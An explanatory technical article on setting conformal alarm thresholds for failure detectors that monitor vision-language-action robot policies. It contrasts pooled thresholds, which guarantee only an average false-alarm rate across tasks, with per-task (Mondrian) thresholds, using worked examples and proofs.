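# Pooled and per-task conformal thresholds for robot failure detectors

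## How a failure score becomes an alarm

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "press the button" or "unfold the cloth". In robotics, a policy is whatever turns a robot's observations into its next movements. A VLA is a generalist policy because the same network can attempt many tasks. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes VLAs as combining pretrained vision-language representations with large robot datasets that span many tasks and robot bodies.

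At each planning step, the model takes in the images, the instruction and the robot's current state, and outputs a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, and then the model plans again. Chunk length varies widely between models. In the *FailureSpot* experiments (Ma et al., 2026), π0 plans 50 actions at a time and the related π0-FAST plans 10, and the robot executes five of them before the next plan. OpenVLA outputs one action per step.

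*SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) cites evaluations in which VLAs succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at unfamiliar ones. A failed attempt can break things or hurt someone, so it is useful to have a second, much smaller program that monitors the attempt and signals a stop when it seems to be going wrong.

A rollout is one attempt by the robot at one task, and it ends in success or failure. At each moment of the rollout, the detector computes a failure score, which is higher when failure looks more likely. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that the score need not be a probability. It can be a distance or a running sum, on any scale. So the operator cannot tell from a score of 0.7 alone whether to intervene. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the detector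 raises an alarm when the score first crosses it.

The detector can raise a false alarm, which interrupts a rollout that would have succeeded, or miss a failure, which lets a bad rollout continue. The false-alarm rate, which many papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of successful rollouts in which the detector raises an alarm at any time. The detection rate is the share of failed rollouts in which it raises one. Lowering the threshold increases both rates.

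If the threshold is constant over time, the detector raises an alarm during a rollout if and only if the rollout's highest score exceeds the threshold. Each rollout can therefore be represented by its peak score, and the choice of threshold depends on how high the peaks of successful rollouts tend to be.

### The threshold and its proof

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach a guaranteed error rate to almost any score, without assuming a particular shape for its distribution. The "split" version keeps some data out of training as a calibration set, which for a failure detector consists of successful rollouts. The operator also picks a target level α, the false-alarm rate they will accept.

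Each of the n calibration successes has a peak score, and the threshold q is the k-th smallest of these peaks. Here k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If k is larger than n, no such peak exists, so the threshold is infinite and the detector never raises an alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) offers this constant threshold as one option for its detector, FIPER.

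The proof that it works is a counting argument. We assume that the peak of a new successful rollout and the n calibration peaks are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. We also assume for now that no two peaks are equal. If we rank all n+1 peaks by size, every ordering is equally likely, so the new peak is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n+1.

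The new peak exceeds q exactly when at least k calibration peaks lie below it, which is to say when its rank is k+1 or higher. There are n+1−k such ranks, so

P(false alarm) = (n+1−k)/(n+1) = 1 − k/(n+1) ≤ α,

where the last step holds because k is at least (1−α)(n+1). Ties do no harm. If a coin toss settles the order of equal peaks, a new peak that is strictly above q still has a rank of at least k+1, so the probability can only fall. Without ties, the same count shows that the false-alarm rate lies above α − 1/(n+1), so the method does not set the threshold much higher than it has to.

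With 19 calibration successes and α = 0.1, k = ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest peak, which is the second largest. A new success triggers a false alarm only if its peak ranks 19th or 20th among all 20 peaks, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

The "+1" in the formula matters when data are scarce. With ten successes, a naive 90th percentile would put the threshold at the ninth smallest peak. The new peak would exceed that threshold if it ranked 10th or 11th of the eleven, so the false-alarm rate would be 2/11, or about 18%. The conformal formula gives k = ⌈0.9 × 11⌉ = 10, which raises the threshold to the largest of the ten peaks and lowers the false-alarm rate to 1/11, or about 9%.

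Small calibration sets also limit which targets are possible. A finite threshold exists only if n is at least 1/α − 1, which means 9 successes for a 10% target, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. This matters in robotics because each rollout takes time on a physical machine. Römer and colleagues had ten successful rollouts for each of their two real-robot tasks, and they averaged their results over target levels from 1% to 10%. With ten rollouts, the rank formula gives a finite threshold only at the 10% level.

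### What the bound leaves open

The probability in the proof is taken over the random draws of both the new rollout and the calibration set. The bound therefore holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have collected. For the set the operator did collect, the true false-alarm rate may be above or below α, and it may be far from α if the set contains few rollouts.

The bound also applies only to successful rollouts, and its proof doesn't require the score to be related to failure. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy the bound too, and at α = 0.1 it would catch roughly one failure in ten. Römer and colleagues state that their bound measures how well the detector recognizes successes, and that a similar result for failures would require failure data, which their method deliberately avoids.

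For the same reason, an operator cannot use the bound to judge how likely an alarm is to be real. Gu and colleagues write that when a score leaves the conformal band, one can declare a failure "with nominal confidence 1−α". At α = 0.1, this means that the false-alarm rate among successful rollouts is bounded at 10%, not that an alarm has a 90% chance of being right. If 20 of 100 rollouts fail and the false-alarm rate is exactly 10%, the 80 successes produce 8 false alarms. A detector that catches 80% of the failures also raises 16 true alarms, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. A detector that catches only 20% raises 4 true alarms, so only one-third are real, even though the conformal guarantee is the same.

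Podolinsky and colleagues close part of this gap by adding failed rollouts to the calibration set. They use a procedure called Learn then Test to search for thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate below one target and the share of failures caught before their onset above another, with high probability over the calibration data. From these two bounds and an estimate of how often the robot fails, Bayes' rule gives a lower limit on the chance that an alarm is real. The method needs failed rollouts labeled with when each failure began. Sometimes no threshold can meet both targets, and the procedure returns none.

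### When rollouts are exchangeable

The argument requires exchangeability, which is a weaker condition than independence. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but some dependent draws are too. If someone shuffles a fixed pool of rollouts and splits it into two piles, the piles are not independent, because a rollout in one cannot be in the other. The rollouts are still exchangeable, because only the shuffle determined which pile each one went into.

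The assumption holds in that case. Podolinsky and colleagues split the episodes of their training tasks into 65% for training, 15% for validation, 10% for calibration and 10% for testing. A successful test episode could just as easily have landed in the calibration group, so the false-alarm bound applies to it.

The assumption fails in the towel experiments of *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Two robot arms had to fold a red towel twice and push it to the corner of a table. The towel started out flat in the ordinary setting, but in the changed setting it started out crumpled with a blue spatula next to it, and the policy had seen neither in training. In a second task, wiping up a spill, the changed setting had a green towel, while the training data had only white and gray ones. The robot still succeeded in some of the rollouts in the changed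 settings. But most detectors calibrated on successes from the ordinary settings got worse there, and some flagged every rollout as a failure.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to poorer-quality successes in the changed scenes. The arms moved slowly or jittered, and the scores were higher than in ordinary successes. The researchers suggest that some of these rollouts should perhaps count as failures. Either way, a new peak from such a scene is much more likely to rank near the top than the proof allows.

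Some changes of scene do less damage. In simulation, the same researchers moved the camera up 10 cm in the middle of a rollout, and thresholds from ordinary successes still worked well. The proof requires only that the peak scores be exchangeable, and two different scenes can still produce similar scores. But an operator cannot know whether the scores will be similar without collecting successes in the new scene.

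### A limit that moves with time

Many failure scores drift during a rollout, even when all goes well. A score might start near zero and climb as the robot reaches the difficult part of the task. A constant threshold high enough to avoid false alarms during the difficult part is then too lenient at the start.

Another option is to set the threshold separately at each moment, at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores for that moment. This controls the false-alarm rate at any single moment but not over a whole rollout, because a successful rollout can cross the threshold at any of its many moments. Römer and colleagues note that their guarantee does not extend to this kind of threshold, so the operator loses the bound on false alarms. In their tests, which included altered scenes, FIPER with such a threshold raised alarms in 35% of successful rollouts, against 13% with the constant conformal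 threshold. It also caught 91% of failures, against 59%, and caught them earlier.

The functional conformal band gets a moving limit and keeps the guarantee. The method comes from the statisticians Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini, who developed it for data in the form of whole curves. Xu and colleagues brought it into a failure detector for robots, FAIL-Detect, which works on one task at a time and learns from successful rollouts only. Its construction has four steps:

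1. Split the calibration successes into two parts, A and B.
2. From part A, compute the mean score μ(t) at each time t, along with a scale s(t) for how far successful scores usually stray from the mean at that time.
3. For each rollout in part B, compute the largest scaled excess over the mean, D = max over t of (score(t) − μ(t))/s(t).
4. Take a high quantile h of these values of D, and set the upper limit at μ(t) + h·s(t).

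(The appendix of the FAIL-Detect paper prints the difference in step 3 the other way round, as mean minus score. An upper limit needs score minus mean.)

Suppose h = 2. The limit is 0.4 at a moment when the scores of successful rollouts average 0.2 with a scale of 0.1, and 0.8 later, when they average 0.5 with a scale of 0.15. A score of 0.6 would raise an alarm at the first moment but not at the second.

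The earlier proof carries over almost unchanged, because D is also a peak score, taken after subtracting the mean from the original score and dividing by the scale. A new rollout crosses the moving limit at some time exactly when its D exceeds h. The mean and scale are already fixed from part A, so the D values in part B and the new rollout's D are exchangeable. The rank argument then applies, with n the number of rollouts in part B and h the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest of their D values.

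The function s(t) can be constant, which makes the limit run parallel to the mean. The adaptive version drops the most extreme rollouts in part A and sets s(t) to the largest remaining deviation from the mean at time t, so the band is wider where normal scores vary more. The method's main drawback is that it needs more data, since rollouts in part A do not count toward the rank. This hardly matters in simulation but matters more on a physical robot. For a simulated task in which the robot puts a square nut on a peg, Xu and colleagues used 269 successes for the mean and another 629 for the width.

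### SAFE, a detector for many tasks

FAIL-Detect needs a new detector for each task. This suits a policy that does only one thing, but it is impractical for a VLA, which may receive an instruction that nobody has tried before. Gu and colleagues therefore built SAFE, a single detector that learns from rollouts of several tasks and must then work on tasks for which it has no rollouts.

SAFE uses the VLA's internal features, taken from the last layer before the network produces actions. Plots of these features motivated this choice. When Gu and colleagues projected the features of π0-FAST onto two dimensions, failing rollouts from different tasks fell in the same region, which they named the "failure zone", while successful rollouts stayed outside it. But OpenVLA's failures formed many small clusters, and the plot for a real robot showed no clear separation.

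The score has two versions. SAFE-MLP passes the features of each moment through a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. The score is the running sum of these numbers over the rollout, so it can only rise, and its last value is always its highest. SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which carries memory from one moment to the next, and outputs a new score between 0 and 1 at each moment. This score can fall if the robot recovers. Both networks have only one or two layers and add less than a millisecond to each step.

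A moving limit is useful for a running sum. Each step adds less than 1, so a constant threshold of 50 could not raise an alarm in the first 50 steps, however badly the rollout was going. With a band, the detector can compare the sum with what successful rollouts had accumulated by the same step.

Gu and colleagues train on both successful and failed rollouts, with one label for each whole rollout. Training pushes the score up at every moment of a failed rollout and down at every moment of a successful one. Nobody has to mark when the failure began, but the normal opening of a failed rollout therefore counts as failure. They calibrate on successes only, using the one-sided band of Xu and colleagues with the adaptive scale. Ma and colleagues calibrate their later detector with the same kind of band.

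The experiments divide tasks into seen and unseen. Seen tasks supply the rollouts for training and calibration, and unseen tasks are used only for testing. The researchers repeated each experiment with different random choices of unseen tasks.

| Setting | Tasks | Of these, unseen | Rollouts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, simulated, long household tasks | 10 | 3 | 50 |
| SimplerEnv, simulated, for each of two robots | 4 | 1 | 100 |
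| Franka arm, real | 13 | 3 | 60 (30 successes, 30 failures) |

On LIBERO-10, the seven seen tasks have 50 rollouts each. Training uses 60% of these 350 rollouts, and the other 140 are held out. OpenVLA succeeds in 53.7% of its rollouts on this benchmark, which leaves about 75 successes for calibration, or roughly eleven per task. Constructing the band then requires splitting these successes into two parts. On SimplerEnv, a third of the rollouts of seen tasks are held out.

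In LIBERO-10, the simulator ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed rollouts run until time is up. A detector that only counted seconds would therefore look perfect. To avoid this, Gu and colleagues cut all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one when comparing how well scores separate failures from successes.

The conformal proof does not strictly apply to SAFE, even on seen tasks. The researchers used the held-back rollouts to choose settings such as the learning rate, then calibrated on the successes among those same rollouts. Because the calibration rollouts helped select the detector and a fresh rollout did not, the two are not strictly exchangeable, as the proof requires. The search covered only a few values for each setting, so the effect is probably minor. Römer and colleagues went further and used one set of rollouts for both training and calibration.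 They acknowledge that their bound strictly requires two separate sets, but report that the shortcut worked well.

The unseen tasks are a bigger problem because a success at a new task is not drawn from the same pool as successes at the old tasks. Its scores may be higher throughout, as those of the crumpled towel were. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, and false alarms exceeded the target on three of their five combinations of policy and benchmark. They still use the band as a principled way to choose a limit.

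SAFE calibrates a single band on the pooled successes of all seen tasks. The proof assumes that a new success is drawn from the same mixture of tasks, in which tasks with more successes have more weight. On one of the SimplerEnv robots, the policy puts an eggplant in a basket in 88% of rollouts and stacks a cube in 43%. When both are seen tasks, the eggplant task supplies about twice as many calibration successes as the cube task, and the resulting band applies to both.

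## What one shared threshold guarantees, and how a single task can exceed it

If one detector monitors both the eggplant task and the cube task, successes from both count toward its false-alarm rate. Let wₖ be task k's share of all successful rollouts, and let fₖ be the false-alarm rate among the successes of task k alone. A success picked at random comes from task k with probability wₖ, and it then has a false alarm with probability fₖ. Adding this up over all tasks gives

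pooled false-alarm rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … = Σ wₖfₖ.

The shares add up to 1, so the pooled rate is a weighted average of the task rates. The conformal proof bounds this average at α if new successes come from the same mix of tasks as the calibration successes. It does not separately bound any task's rate fₖ.

Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee, because it averages over tasks, rollouts and calibration sets. A task-conditional guarantee would bound each task's false-alarm rate separately. Papers often describe a marginal guarantee in words that suggest a task-conditional one. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which describes a VLA failure detector with the same kind of moving band as SAFE, gives the bound "for any new successful rollout". The bound holds for a rollout drawn at random from the mix of tasks, but it doesn't necessarily hold for one that the operator already knows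 is cube stacking.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Podolinsky and colleagues tested a single threshold on peak scores in 14 runs on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark with more than 200 tasks. On held-back rollouts of seen tasks, the threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57–71% of the runs. This is consistent with the theorem, because a threshold whose average false-alarm rate is close to α has to exceed α in many runs.

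Some detectors bound the average only approximately. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the empirical quantile of the calibration values without the "+1" correction, and describes the resulting level as approximate. A larger calibration set reduces this error but not the differences between tasks.

### How far one task can exceed the target

No term in the weighted sum can be negative, so wₖfₖ alone can't exceed α. A false-alarm rate can't exceed 1 either, which gives

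fₖ ≤ min(1, α/wₖ).

With ten equally common tasks and α = 0.1, the limit on each task's false-alarm rate is 0.1/0.1 = 1, so one task can have an alarm in every successful rollout as long as the other nine have none. This happens when the task's lowest peak score is above the highest peak of any other task. Its peaks then make up the highest tenth of the pooled peaks, and the threshold falls just below them.

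With a finite calibration set, the tenth task's false-alarm rate is slightly lower. A set of 999 successes drawn at random from the ten tasks will sometimes contain more than the expected hundred from the tenth task, which raises the threshold into the range of that task's peaks. Averaged over all such sets, the rate is about 96%.

With equal shares, the limit for one task is α times the number of tasks, so each task has less protection as the set grows. At α = 0.1, the limit is 30% for the three seen tasks in *FailureSpot*, 70% for the seven seen LIBERO-10 tasks in *SAFE*, and 100% for the ten seen tasks on SAFE's real Franka arm. In one LIBERO-X split with 175 seen tasks, 17 tasks could have an alarm in every success without pushing the pooled rate above 10%.

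The weighted sum does limit how widespread high false-alarm rates can be. At α = 0.1, tasks with false-alarm rates of 50% or more can supply at most 20% of all successes, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 10%.

An operator could also use the bound in reverse, lowering the pooled target to 1% to keep the false-alarm rate of all ten tasks under 10% with one threshold. But a finite threshold at 1% requires at least 99 calibration successes, and it will be so high that the detector misses many failures in tasks with low scores.

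### A milder example

The worst case requires one task's scores to be completely separate from the rest, but a moderate difference is enough to cause trouble. Suppose that the peak scores of successful rollouts follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 in nine tasks and 1.5 in the tenth, and all ten tasks have equal shares. If Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, a threshold q with an average false-alarm rate of 10% must satisfy

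0.9·Q(q) + 0.1·Q(q − 1.5) = 0.1.

The solution is q ≈ 1.57, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 6% in each of the nine tasks and 47% in the tenth. The tenth task has a tenth of the successes but nearly half of the false alarms. An operator who checks only the overall rate will see 10% and conclude that the detector is working as intended.

The overall rate also depends on which tasks people ask the robot to do, even when the robot, the scores and the threshold stay the same. If the tenth task grows to half of all successes after calibration, the overall rate rises to (6% + 47%)/2, or about 27%. If people stop asking for that task, the rate falls to 6%.

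Calibrating on the new mix would bring the average back to 10%, but the tasks would still differ:

| Tenth task's share of calibration successes | Threshold | False-alarm rate, other nine tasks | False-alarm rate, tenth task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 1.38 | 8% | 55% |
| 10% | 1.57 | 6% | 47% |
| 50% | 2.37 | 1% | 19% |

The first row is what happens when the tenth task is also the hardest. The weights in the sum are shares of successes, not of attempts. If task k makes up a share aₖ of the attempts and the robot succeeds in a fraction pₖ of them, then

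wₖ = aₖpₖ / Σ aⱼpⱼ.

Suppose the robot attempts all ten tasks equally often and succeeds 90% of the time in nine of them but only 30% of the time in the tenth. The tenth task's share of successes is then 0.3/(9 × 0.9 + 0.3), or 3.6%. This small share lowers the shared threshold to 1.38 and raises the task's false-alarm rate to 55%. If every alarm ends the attempt, the robot's success rate at this task falls from 30% to about 14%, a larger proportional drop than in any of the other nine.

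Improving the policy can also break the guarantee. If retraining raises the success rate of the tenth task to 90% without changing the distribution of its peak scores, the old threshold of 1.38 gives an average false-alarm rate of 13%.

Success rates in real benchmarks vary enough that a shared threshold can allow a much higher false-alarm rate on some tasks than on others. For the simulated Google robot in *SAFE*, they range from 40% for putting an apple in a drawer to 80% for closing a drawer. If opening a drawer is the unseen task, the apple task accounts for about 20% of the successes from the three seen tasks, and closing the drawer accounts for 41%. At α = 0.1, the false-alarm limit is therefore 49% for the apple task and 25% for closing the drawer.

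Gu and colleagues balanced successes and failures in every Franka task, so a task's difficulty did not affect its weight in calibration. In ordinary use, a robot would succeed more often at its easier tasks. If the harder tasks have high scores, balanced calibration gives them more weight than they would have in use, and the average false-alarm rate in use will tend to be below the target, though a hard task can still have a high false-alarm rate.

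### Why scores differ between tasks

One cause is rollout length. The SAFE-MLP score is a running sum, so it can grow larger in a longer task. Gu and colleagues set time limits on the real robot that ranged from 200 steps, for pressing a button or closing a drawer, to 500, for unfolding a cloth or setting a cup upright. If the network adds 0.1 at each step of an ordinary success, the score ends at 20 in the button task and 50 in the cloth task. A constant threshold of 40 would flag every ordinary cloth rollout and miss a button rollout in which the network's output was nearly double its normal value.

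A moving band removes part of this difference, but different tasks can be at different stages at the same step. By step 150, one rollout may have finished pressing a button while another has barely started on the cloth. In two successful real-robot rollouts that Gu and colleagues plotted, the score stopped rising once the task was complete. The average curve therefore mixes finished and unfinished rollouts. *VLA-FAIL* uses a constant threshold because a time-dependent one does not suit episodes of very different lengths, such as those in its drawer task.

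Pooling also affects the band's center, because the mean over dissimilar tasks may not be close to a typical score for any of them. Suppose successful rollouts score around 0.2 throughout one task and around 0.6 throughout another, and each task supplies half of the successes. The pooled mean is 0.4, and the scale s(t), which is meant to measure how much normal scores vary, mostly measures the gap between the two tasks. Only the high-scoring task's successes lie above the mean, so the largest 10% of the scaled deviations all come from that task. At α = 0.1 its false-alarm rate is about 20%, the limit α/w for a share of one half. The low-scoring task has no false alarms, but its failures are harder to detect. For example, a failing rollout whose score triples from 0.2 to 0.6 stays inside the band.

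A task's difficulty can raise scores before the robot moves. SAFE-LSTM trains with cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the score equals the probability of failure given the detector's inputs so far. At the first step, the VLA's features already contain the instruction and the scene. In SimplerEnv, the robot fails in 57% of cube-stacking rollouts and 12% of eggplant rollouts. A perfectly trained detector that could distinguish the two tasks would start near 0.57 for the cube and 0.12 for the eggplant, leaving aside the weights that Gu and colleagues use to balance successes and failures. A successful cube rollout would therefore start closer to the shared threshold than a successful eggplant rollout.

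One of SAFE's results may reflect this. Gu and colleagues report that SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO after the first timestep, and present this as early forecasting. The robot had done almost nothing by then, so the score must have come mainly from the task, the starting scene or the first planned movements. Such a forecast can be useful, but successful attempts that start in the same situation are likely to score high too.

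### Ranking within a task and across tasks

Researchers often compare failure scores by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC requires no threshold, but researchers must choose which rollouts to compare.

Pooled AUROC compares rollouts across all tasks, so a score can do well just by recognizing the difficult ones. Suppose a score is simply high for every cube rollout and low for every eggplant rollout. With 100 rollouts of each, there are 57 cube failures, 12 eggplant failures, 43 cube successes and 88 eggplant successes. The pooled AUROC is

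(57 × 88 + ½ × (57 × 43 + 12 × 88)) / (69 × 131) ≈ 0.75.

Within each of the two tasks, every rollout gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The operator cannot use the score to tell whether a particular cube rollout is going wrong, and any threshold between the two tasks' scores flags every successful cube rollout.

SAFE's scores reflect more than task difficulty. Each SimplerEnv robot has only one unseen task, so its AUROC on unseen tasks compares rollouts within a single task. Gu and colleagues report average unseen-task AUROCs of 0.85 for SAFE-MLP and 0.80 for SAFE-LSTM. Recognizing difficult tasks could not help on the Franka arm either, because every task had equal numbers of successes and failures. SAFE-MLP reached 0.87 there on seen tasks but only 0.64 on unseen ones.

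Elapsed time is a more extreme case of a score that does well for the wrong reason. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure monitor that keeps learning after deployment and tests it mostly in simulation with a VLA called SmolVLA. As a check, the paper also tests a score based only on elapsed time. On nine tasks from the LIBERO-Spatial suite, this score caught every failure at a false-alarm rate of 0.101.

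Failed LIBERO rollouts always run until the time limit, so a timer that raises an alarm once about 90% of the successes have finished can catch every failure. It raises false alarms only on the slowest successes, but it detects failures late. When Jadhav and colleagues cut the rollouts to equal length within each task, as Gu and colleagues had done, the within-task AUROC of elapsed time was exactly 0.500. A detector can therefore have a high detection rate at a pooled false-alarm rate of 10% without being able to recognize a failure in progress.

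The benefit of updating their own monitor also depended on whether AUROC was pooled or computed within tasks. Across five simulated test suites and the suite on which they designed the method, updates raised the monitor's pooled AUROC by 0.020 to 0.107. Within tasks, the change ranged from a loss of 0.008 to a gain of 0.050, with no clear gain on the suite that used the researchers' own fine-tuned policy. Some of the pooled improvement may therefore come from separating easy tasks from hard ones more accurately.

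### An online threshold has the same weakness

Jadhav and colleagues also adjust the alarm threshold during deployment. It starts at a conformal quantile and moves only after successful rollouts, because only those can have false alarms. With their settings, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The threshold can stay level only if about one success has a false alarm for every nine that don't, which matches the target false alarm rate of 10%.

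This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on exchangeability. The threshold's net change is 0.05 × (number of false alarms − 0.1 × number of successes). Peak scores lie between 0 and 1, so this change can't exceed 1.05 in either direction. After N successes, the false-alarm rate is therefore within 1.05/(0.05N), or 21/N, of 10%, which is about two percentage points for a thousand successes.

The bound covers only the overall false-alarm rate across all conditions. In the simulations, that rate was 8.2–8.9% across the suites. Under compound drift, where the researchers changed the lighting and the objects' colors together, the rate was 19–37%.

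The weighted sum applies here too, with conditions in place of tasks. SmolVLA failed in 45–78% of rollouts under compound drift, so this condition contributed few successes and had little weight in the total. The threshold also had few chances to adapt, because if 77% of the rollouts in a 60-rollout block fail, only the 14 or so successes can move it.

### The case for pooling

Pooling helps when data are scarce because all tasks' calibration successes are used to set one threshold. If we use all of SAFE's 75 or so calibration successes on LIBERO-10 to set a constant threshold at α = 0.1, the true pooled false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With separate thresholds, each task would have only about eleven successes, and its false-alarm rate would vary much more.

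A shared threshold also works without anyone deciding which task the robot is doing. That decision can be hard, because people can phrase an instruction in many ways and combine several tasks in one request. Even a benchmark can have several reasonable definitions of a task. Podolinsky and colleagues group the LIBERO-X tasks by eight broad skills, such as pushing a button or stacking objects, and also by narrower combinations of skill, object and location. Anyone setting a threshold for each task has to choose one of these levels.

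There is also a theoretical argument for a single cut-off, based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933. Let x be everything the detector observes in a rollout. The likelihood ratio L(x) is the probability of x in a failed rollout divided by its probability in a successful one. The lemma states that, among all alarm rules with an average false-alarm rate of at most α, the rule "raise an alarm when L(x) > c" has the highest average detection rate, if c is set so that its average false-alarm rate equals α.

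To see why, compare this rule with any other that has the same or a lower false-alarm rate. Let A be the set of observations where only the likelihood-ratio rule raises an alarm, and B the set where only the other rule does. Write P₁ for probabilities among failures and P₀ for probabilities among successes. Every x in A has a ratio above c, so P₁(A) ≥ c·P₀(A). Every x in B has a ratio of at most c, so P₁(B) ≤ c·P₀(B). Therefore

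P₁(A) − P₁(B) ≥ c·(P₀(A) − P₀(B)) ≥ 0.

The left side is the difference in detection rates. The last step holds because the likelihood-ratio rule's false-alarm rate is at least as high as the other rule's.

The lemma still applies when x includes the task. For a rollout of task k, the full ratio is the within-task ratio times vₖ/wₖ, where vₖ is the task's share of all failures. An alarm therefore needs less evidence on a task that supplies many failures and few successes. Equal false-alarm rates across tasks are usually not optimal for the average.

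Suppose two tasks each contribute half of the successes and half of the failures, and peak scores in successful runs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both tasks. Peak scores in failed runs have mean 3 in the first task and mean 1 in the second, so failures are much easier to detect in the first. Separate thresholds that give each task a 10% false-alarm rate detect 67% of failures on average. A single threshold on the likelihood ratio detects 70% at the same average false-alarm rate, but its false-alarm rate is 5% in the first task and 15% in the second.

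The lemma supports a single threshold on the likelihood ratio, not on whatever score the detector produces. In the earlier ten-task example, suppose the tenth task's peaks are 1.5 higher for both failures and successes, perhaps because its rollouts are longer. Suppose also that failed peaks average 2 above successful ones in every task, and that each task has an equal share of the failures. The raw threshold of 1.57 then detects about 70% of failures on average and gives the tenth task a higher false-alarm rate than the others. If we first subtract 1.5 from the tenth task's scores, one threshold detects 76% of failures with a 10% false-alarm rate in every task.

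### Do learned scores meet the premise?

Nothing in SAFE-MLP's loss makes its running sum of scores a likelihood ratio, even with unlimited training data. The loss adds the scores of successful rollouts and subtracts those of failed ones. For any given set of features, it is therefore linear in the network's output, which ranges from 0 to 1. The ideal output is 1 if failures have more total weight than successes at those features, and 0 otherwise. Under this ideal, a moment with a slight excess of failures adds as much to the sum as a moment from which the robot almost never recovers. In practice, the small network and a penalty on large network weights keep outputs between these extremes.

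SAFE-LSTM comes closer because its ideal score is a failure probability, adjusted for the balance of successes and failures in training, that rises and falls with the likelihood ratio. But the alarm depends on how high the score gets relative to a band that changes over time, and ranking rollouts by their peak probability may not give the same order as ranking them by the likelihood ratio of everything observed. In the Franka arm data, every task also had a 50% failure rate by design, so the detector could not learn how often each task fails in ordinary use.

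Detectors that learn only from successes, such as the one by Xu and colleagues, can estimate how likely an observation is among successes, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. They have no failure data for estimating the numerator. Ranking observations by how unusual they are gives the same order as the likelihood ratio only if failures are spread evenly over all possible observations. For example, a rollout with a new towel can be unusual without being likely to fail.

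Jadhav and colleagues provide an indirect empirical test of whether the original score remains a likelihood ratio after lighting, objects or camera positions change. Their method keeps the network's internal features fixed and changes only the weights that combine them into a score. If the original score were still a likelihood ratio, no other combination of the same features could rank failures better, yet refitting the weights improved pooled AUROC on all six suites. Before the first change of conditions, refitting brought no gain within tasks, and on most suites it made the ranking slightly worse. The original score was therefore closer to the ideal under its training conditions, although this comparison cannot show that it was optimal even there.

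## A separate threshold for each task

When successful rollouts score higher in some tasks than in others, an operator can give each task its own threshold. Vladimir Vovk, David Lindsay, Ilia Nouretdinov and Alex Gammerman introduced the general method in *Mondrian Confidence Machine*, a 2003 technical report. "Confidence machine" was an early name for a conformal predictor. The method sorts examples into categories that don't overlap and compares a new example only with earlier ones in the same category. It is named after the painter Piet Mondrian, who divided his canvases into rectangles. Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) applies the method to split conformal prediction, the version that failure detectors use.

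With tasks as the categories, calibration works like this:

1. Sort the calibration successes by task. Task k has nₖ of them.
2. For each task, set the threshold qₖ at the ⌈(1−α)(nₖ+1)⌉-th smallest of that task's own peak scores.
3. When the robot starts a rollout of task k, use qₖ.

Only the threshold changes from task to task. A single detector, trained on all tasks together, can still supply the scores.

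### The guarantee for each task

The proof repeats the rank argument for one task at a time. Suppose we know the task of every calibration rollout, and the new rollout belongs to task k. We assume that the peak of a new success at this task and the nₖ calibration peaks from the same task are exchangeable. The new peak is then equally likely to hold any of nₖ+1 ranks, and it exceeds qₖ only if it holds one of the top ⌊α(nₖ+1)⌋, where these brackets mean rounding down. Therefore

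P(false alarm | task k) ≤ ⌊α(nₖ+1)⌋/(nₖ+1) ≤ α.

With a separate threshold for each task, every task has an expected false-alarm rate of at most α. A pooled threshold lacks this task-conditional guarantee. The proof for each task uses only that task's scores, so the tasks can differ in any way. The mix of tasks can also change after calibration, because the overall expected false-alarm rate is a weighted average of the per-task rates and so remains at most α.

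In the earlier example with ten tasks, the peaks of successful rollouts had a mean of 0 in nine tasks and 1.5 in the tenth. With plenty of calibration data and α = 0.1, the per-task thresholds are 1.28 for the nine tasks and 2.78 for the tenth. Switching from the pooled threshold to these lowers the tenth task's false-alarm rate from 47% to 10% and raises the rate in the other nine from 6% to 10%. If the peaks of failed rollouts average 2 above those of successful ones, the detection rate rises from 67% to 76% in the nine tasks and falls from 97% to 76% in the tenth.

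A per-task threshold doesn't help when conditions change within a task. In Xu and colleagues' towel experiments, flat and crumpled towels belonged to the same task, so a per-task threshold calibrated on flat towels would still be too low for crumpled ones.

### What counts as a task

The theorem holds for any grouping that puts each rollout in exactly one group, so the operator has to decide whether a task is an instruction, an object, a scene or some combination of these.

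In its experiments on a real Franka arm, *SAFE* defines a task by its instruction, so putting a lid on a pot and taking it off are separate tasks. *VLA-FAIL* uses broader tasks in its real-robot experiments. In its Mixer task, the robot opens a toy mixer, puts in one of two differently colored cups and closes the mixer. The instruction specifies which cup to use, but both versions count as one task. In its Drawer task, the robot puts all the red cubes into a drawer, and the training scenes contain one, two or three cubes.

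A threshold calibrated on the whole Mixer task bounds the false-alarm rate averaged over both cups, so the rate for one cup can still exceed the target. As with pooled tasks, the average is weighted by each cup's share of the successes. If each cup supplies half of the successes and α = 0.05, one cup could have a false-alarm rate of 10% while the other has none.

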